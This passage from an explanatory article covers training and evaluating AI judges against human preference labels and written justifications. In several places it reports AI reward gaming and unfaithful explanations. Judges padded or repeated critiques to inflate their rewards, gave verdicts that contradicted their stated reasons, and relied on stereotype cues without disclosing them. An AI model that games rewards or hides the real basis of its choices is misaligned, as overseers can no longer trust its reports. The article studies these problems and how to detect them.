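They suggest giving people some pairs twice and seeing whether their labels match. In their model, a labeller treats a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Even careful people are sometimes undecided, so they also guess on a share δ of the pairs they treat carefully. The chance that both labels match is then

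P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful matches 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time, and someone who always guesses matches half the time. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it works even on matters of taste.

Repeat labelling misses any error that a person makes consistently. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate lasting differences between labellers from temporary effects such as tiredness. In their illustration, a labeller marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true one day and false the next, which a repeat would reveal. The same labeller rejects the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can weaken bones both times, so a repeat would miss the error. A written reason could expose this second error, because a reader who knows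 some medicine would see what the labeller had got wrong.

Both kinds of test also need many labels from each person. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend from a few dozen to 100 gold questions. The published part of HelpSteer3-Preference contains only about 20 to 30 labels per person on average, so most of its labellers would have answered more gold questions than real ones.

Reviewing the justifications would have been expensive too. At 26 seconds each, reviewing three justifications once for every published pair would take almost 900 hours, and the real total would be higher because comparing two long chatbot answers takes longer than looking at a web page. People building a dataset like this one could still use a program or an AI reader to pick out the justifications that contradict their own label or one another, and pay people to review only those pairs.

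## Scoring and training AI judges against human reasons

Written justifications can be useful even if nobody audits their labels. In early 2026, two teams at Alibaba used the justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference to check the reasoning of AI judges, and then to train judges to give reasons closer to the labellers'. The trained judges made better choices, but it is harder to establish whether they base those choices on the reasons they learned to write.

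### Two answers leave room for luck

A model that gets the right answer to a long maths problem has probably reasoned correctly, because it could have given any number of wrong answers. An AI judge that guesses between two advertisements is right half the time. Suppose a judge spots what really separates the answers in a share s of pairs and guesses on the rest. Then

share of correct verdicts that were guesses = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

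If s is one half, the judge is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Training that rewards only the verdict reinforces these guesses as strongly as the sound judgements. Developers who train models on maths often drop multiple-choice questions for this reason, or rewrite them so the model has to supply the answer itself. They can't do that with preferences, where the task is to choose between two answers.

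In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' written critiques with the labellers' own. They concluded that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, though some of their individual figures are above that range. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised judge. On maths problems, right answers with bad reasoning were very rare.

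In one of their examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and preferred answer A for its structure. The human critic also preferred A, but because B wrongly gave the weakness of Louis XVI as the main cause.

"Flawed" here means that the critique did not resemble the labeller's, so the accuracy of the figures depends on that comparison. To test the comparison, the researchers decided by hand whether each of 49 critiques by AI judges was sound. They then checked how often AI readers reached the same conclusion, either by assessing the critique directly or by comparing its main points with those in the human critique.

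| AI reader | Asked directly | Compared with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The human critiques helped every reader, but Gemini improved by only nine cases. The researchers don't say whether they had read the human critiques before deciding which of the AI's critiques were sound, which would have biased the comparison. GPT-4o mini scored 27%, far worse than guessing, possibly because it approved nearly every critique when most were flawed. Arunkumar V's AI judges similarly approved almost any reasonable-sounding ground for refusing housing.

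*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a larger check, in which a model and trained raters judged whether the human and AI reasons in each of 300 pairs made the same point. The model and the raters agreed 98.6% of the time. Models therefore seem good at judging whether two reasons match, which is easier than judging whether either is sound.

### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

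Binghai Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team, who compiled the four reasons for the Tips advertisements, built a finer measure called MetaJudge. It uses 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, each with three to seven separate human reasons. The AI judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1, with no credit for vague remarks. Each AI reason can count towards only one human reason, so "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for the missing name, the character limit and the hashtags all at once. For each pair,

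share recovered = total score of the best one-to-one matches / number of human reasons

and the judge's overall score is the average across all pairs.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose advertisement B. o3 wrote that A broke the limit (R3), that A never mentioned Tips (R1), and that B left out the idea of playing in advance but did better on length and name (R4). It recovered three of the four human reasons, missing only the hashtags (R2). o3-mini justified its choice by citing B's heading about ads under 100 characters, its emojis and its clearly labelled options, none of which matched the human reasons.

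o3-mini's worst mistake was to credit B for announcing that it met the limit, without counting. But its remark about the labelled options was true, and earned nothing only because it wasn't on the human list. One of o3's reasons was also better than the human reason it matched. R4 merely notes that B lacks the theme, whereas o3 explained why that didn't decide the matter. MetaJudge gives no extra credit for this.

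The 19 models tested are now old, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would do. Each list pools several labellers' views, so a labeller who contributed two of the four reasons for the advertisements would score 50% on that pair. The limit of five reasons also makes a perfect score impossible on any pair with six or seven.

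The measure is more useful for comparing judges. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the right answer about equally often. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching. Binghai Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training. A low score shows only that a judge wrote different reasons from the labellers.

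Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive points in a reference justification. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of those with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76% | 12% |
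| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 40% |
| RRM-32B | 75% | 59% |

The judges are almost equally accurate but differ greatly in their reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's high score is suspect because the model also wrote the reference justifications, by merging the labellers' comments, and graded the matches. For two other datasets that had no human reasons, it wrote the references after being told which answer had won, so those references are post-hoc rationalizations.

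Lai and colleagues then trained the same language model twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the model's real performance kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. It seems we can learn something about a judge from its reasons that we can't learn from its accuracy. But two judges are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, since the judges differ in other ways.

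### Earlier training on reasons

Researchers were training programs on human reasons by 2007, when Omar Zaidan and colleagues had people highlight the phrases in film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They made copies of the reviews without those phrases, and trained a program to give its verdict with less confidence on the copies than on the originals. This taught the program to rely on the highlighted phrases.

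Later work more often trained models to produce reasons as text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did this for preference pairs. They told a language model which of two answers had won, asked it to explain why, and then trained a chatbot on the pairs and the explanations together:

loss = preference loss − γ log π(reason | prompt, winner, loser)

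The preference loss falls as the chatbot favours the winning answers more. The other term falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to produce the given reason, and γ sets this term's weight. On one dataset, a chatbot trained on 3,000 pairs with reasons did about as well in GPT-4o's evaluation as one trained on 9,000 pairs without them.

Just and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasons mattered. They shuffled the reasons so that each pair came with an explanation of some other pair. A chatbot trained on the shuffled reasons won fewer than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. So extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

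The reasons in this experiment helped even though a language model wrote them afterwards, knowing the winner but with no access to whatever had produced the labels. A justification can evidently be good training material even when it is poor evidence of why a labeller made a choice.

### Paying for the reasons and the label together

Binghai Wang and colleagues trained judges with a reward that depends on both:

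reward = average precision of the reasons × label correctness

Label correctness is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. For average precision, each reason in the judge's list that matches a human one gets a score equal to the share of matching reasons in the list up to and including that reason. Average precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of human reasons.

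For example, suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match. The shares at those points are 1, 1 and 3/4, so

average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.69

The reward is 0.69 if the judge also chose the right answer and 0 if it didn't, however good its reasons. If the three matches had come third, fourth and fifth on the list, the reward for a right answer would have been 0.36. This encourages judges to list the reasons people gave before any others. But the rule doesn't penalise extra reasons at the end of the list, and the researchers dropped the five-reason limit during training, so a judge could gain by adding more.

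Zongqi Wang and colleagues used a more lenient rule. A correct label earns 1 point, plus a bonus of up to 1 point if the judge's reasons overlap enough with the human ones. A judge that correctly chose B for a good reason nobody had written down would earn at least 1 of a possible 2 points, whereas it would earn nothing under Binghai Wang and colleagues' rule.

The stricter rule produced substantial gains over training on labels alone. The table shows Binghai Wang and colleagues' results. JudgeBench and RM-Bench test the judges, and the writing score is for a chatbot trained with the larger judge.

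| Measure | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, smaller judge (14B) | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, larger judge (30B) | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, smaller judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, larger judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot's creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 17% | 25% |

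The gains on JudgeBench are the best argument for training on reasons. JudgeBench's questions have verifiable answers, so a judge can't do better on them just by copying the tastes of HelpSteer3's labellers. The chatbot's seven-point gain in creative writing is also well outside the margin of error, unlike its two-point gain on a set of hard general prompts.

Before any training, the judge recovered 25% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3 and 24% on creative writing. Training on labels alone therefore made its reasons less like people's. It also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. When the reward included reasons, this kind of praise almost disappeared.

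Part of that improvement came from how the human reasons were extracted. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when it extracted them from HelpSteer3, so a judge could seldom earn credit for praise. This may also be why the trained judge recovered barely more reasons than the untrained one on creative writing, where the human lists include strengths as well as faults.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues report smaller gains for their judges. They had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs and trained another model to estimate the bonus for the rest. Their smaller judge averaged 61.6% across seven tests when trained without the bonus, and they report 64.8% with it. But the seven scores they list for training with the bonus average 63.4%, so the real gain is about two points. A chatbot trained with this judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a label-only judge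 and lost 39%.

### What the human lists leave out

Training a judge to match human reasons assumes that the labellers wrote down the right ones. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected preferences and justifications in seven languages for *PRIMEAPE*, and warn that their human justifications may omit other valid reasons. A judge that found a real fault the labeller had missed would score lower for it.

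Their results also show why a coherent justification is not enough. When an AI judge disagreed with the human label, people who read its reasons without seeing the answers could still tell which answer it had preferred 87% of the time. In these cases, the judges' reasons covered 21% to 23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36% to 39% when the verdict was right. Low overlap could therefore warn of a wrong verdict, though some of this difference is unavoidable because the human reasons supported the other answer.

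Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that a judge's reason can differ from the human one and be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method needs no human reasons. It breaks a judge's justification into separate claims and scores three things: whether the answers support the claims, whether the claims cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. A language model lists the important differences without seeing the judge's verdict. The overall score is

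quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

so a justification that fails completely on one count scores zero.

These checks are close to asking whether R1 is true of the advertisements and whether it supports the label. Compared with training on labels alone, training with these checks raised a small judge's score from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. Part of the benefit of training on reasons may therefore come from checking the reasons, whether or not people wrote them. The JudgeBench gain is smaller than the one Binghai Wang and colleagues reported, but the two teams started from different models.

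Human reasons may also be rationalizations, like those of the workers who defended answers they had rejected. If labellers choose answers because they have headings but cite missing product names as the reason, a judge rewarded for matching both their labels and their reasons would learn to favour headings and to give the same false explanation.

### Reasons written but not used

The Alibaba teams provide some of the evidence that judges can learn to write good reasons without using them. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the reward by label correctness discourages such contradictions. But a judge could still choose an answer because of the answer's headings, then list the reasons people usually give for preferring similar answers.

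Zongqi Wang and colleagues encountered cruder forms of reward gaming. When they rewarded a judge for the share of human points it recovered, it wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched points, but after long training the judge started repeating the same critique, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. The team then instructed the model grading the critiques to check for repetition.

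Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran the closest experiment on hidden causes in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, though they studied models answering questions, not judges. They asked a small Llama model to fill in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a client and a toolmaker, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. A reward model that saw only the prompt and the response then chose the best of 16 responses.

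Selecting this way raised the share of stereotyped answers from 57% to 72%, but the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23% to 30%. To see how much the profession mattered, the researchers replaced it with a neutral word such as "person". The profession added 8 percentage points to the share of stereotyped answers before the selection and 21 after it. In a related experiment, they trained models on the reward model's choices. In seven of eight comparisons, the models came to rely more on the forbidden information without a matching rise in how often they acknowledged it.

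This reward model penalised admissions, whereas MetaJudge only compares lists of reasons. But like the reward model, MetaJudge reads only text, so it can't detect a cue that the judge used and left out. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model a label for whether the forbidden information had changed the answer. A project training judges could add a similar label for whether a badge or the order of the answers had changed the judge's verdict.

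Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning is difficult. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward meant to make a model's actions depend on its written reasoning, but faithfulness did not improve. One likely explanation is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to tie explanations to the results of an automatic checker. In a coding task, the model's structured claims matched the checker's results 98.6% of the time, but the surrounding prose described unrelated algorithms.

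A more promising approach rewards disclosure directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a phrase into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. They rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned a phrase that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't. Training raised the correlation between a phrase's influence and its mention from near zero to as much as 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and the improvement held up on new sets of questions. It carried over only weakly to a different kind of inserted phrase, so a judge trained to disclose the effect of dates might still fail to mention the effect of headings.

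Some evidence suggests that training on reasons can also change how a judge decides. Sun and colleagues' judges became less sensitive to the order of the answers, although nothing in the training targeted order. The share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders was up to 14.8 points higher than for the untrained models. Some of that gain could come from the labels, which were also used in training.

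A more direct test would compare a judge trained on labels alone with one trained on labels and human reasons. Researchers could add the name Tips to A's slogans and see how often each judge switches from B to A. If the judge trained on reasons cites the missing name more often than the other judge but is no more likely to switch when the name appears, it has learned to write R1 but not to base its choices on it.
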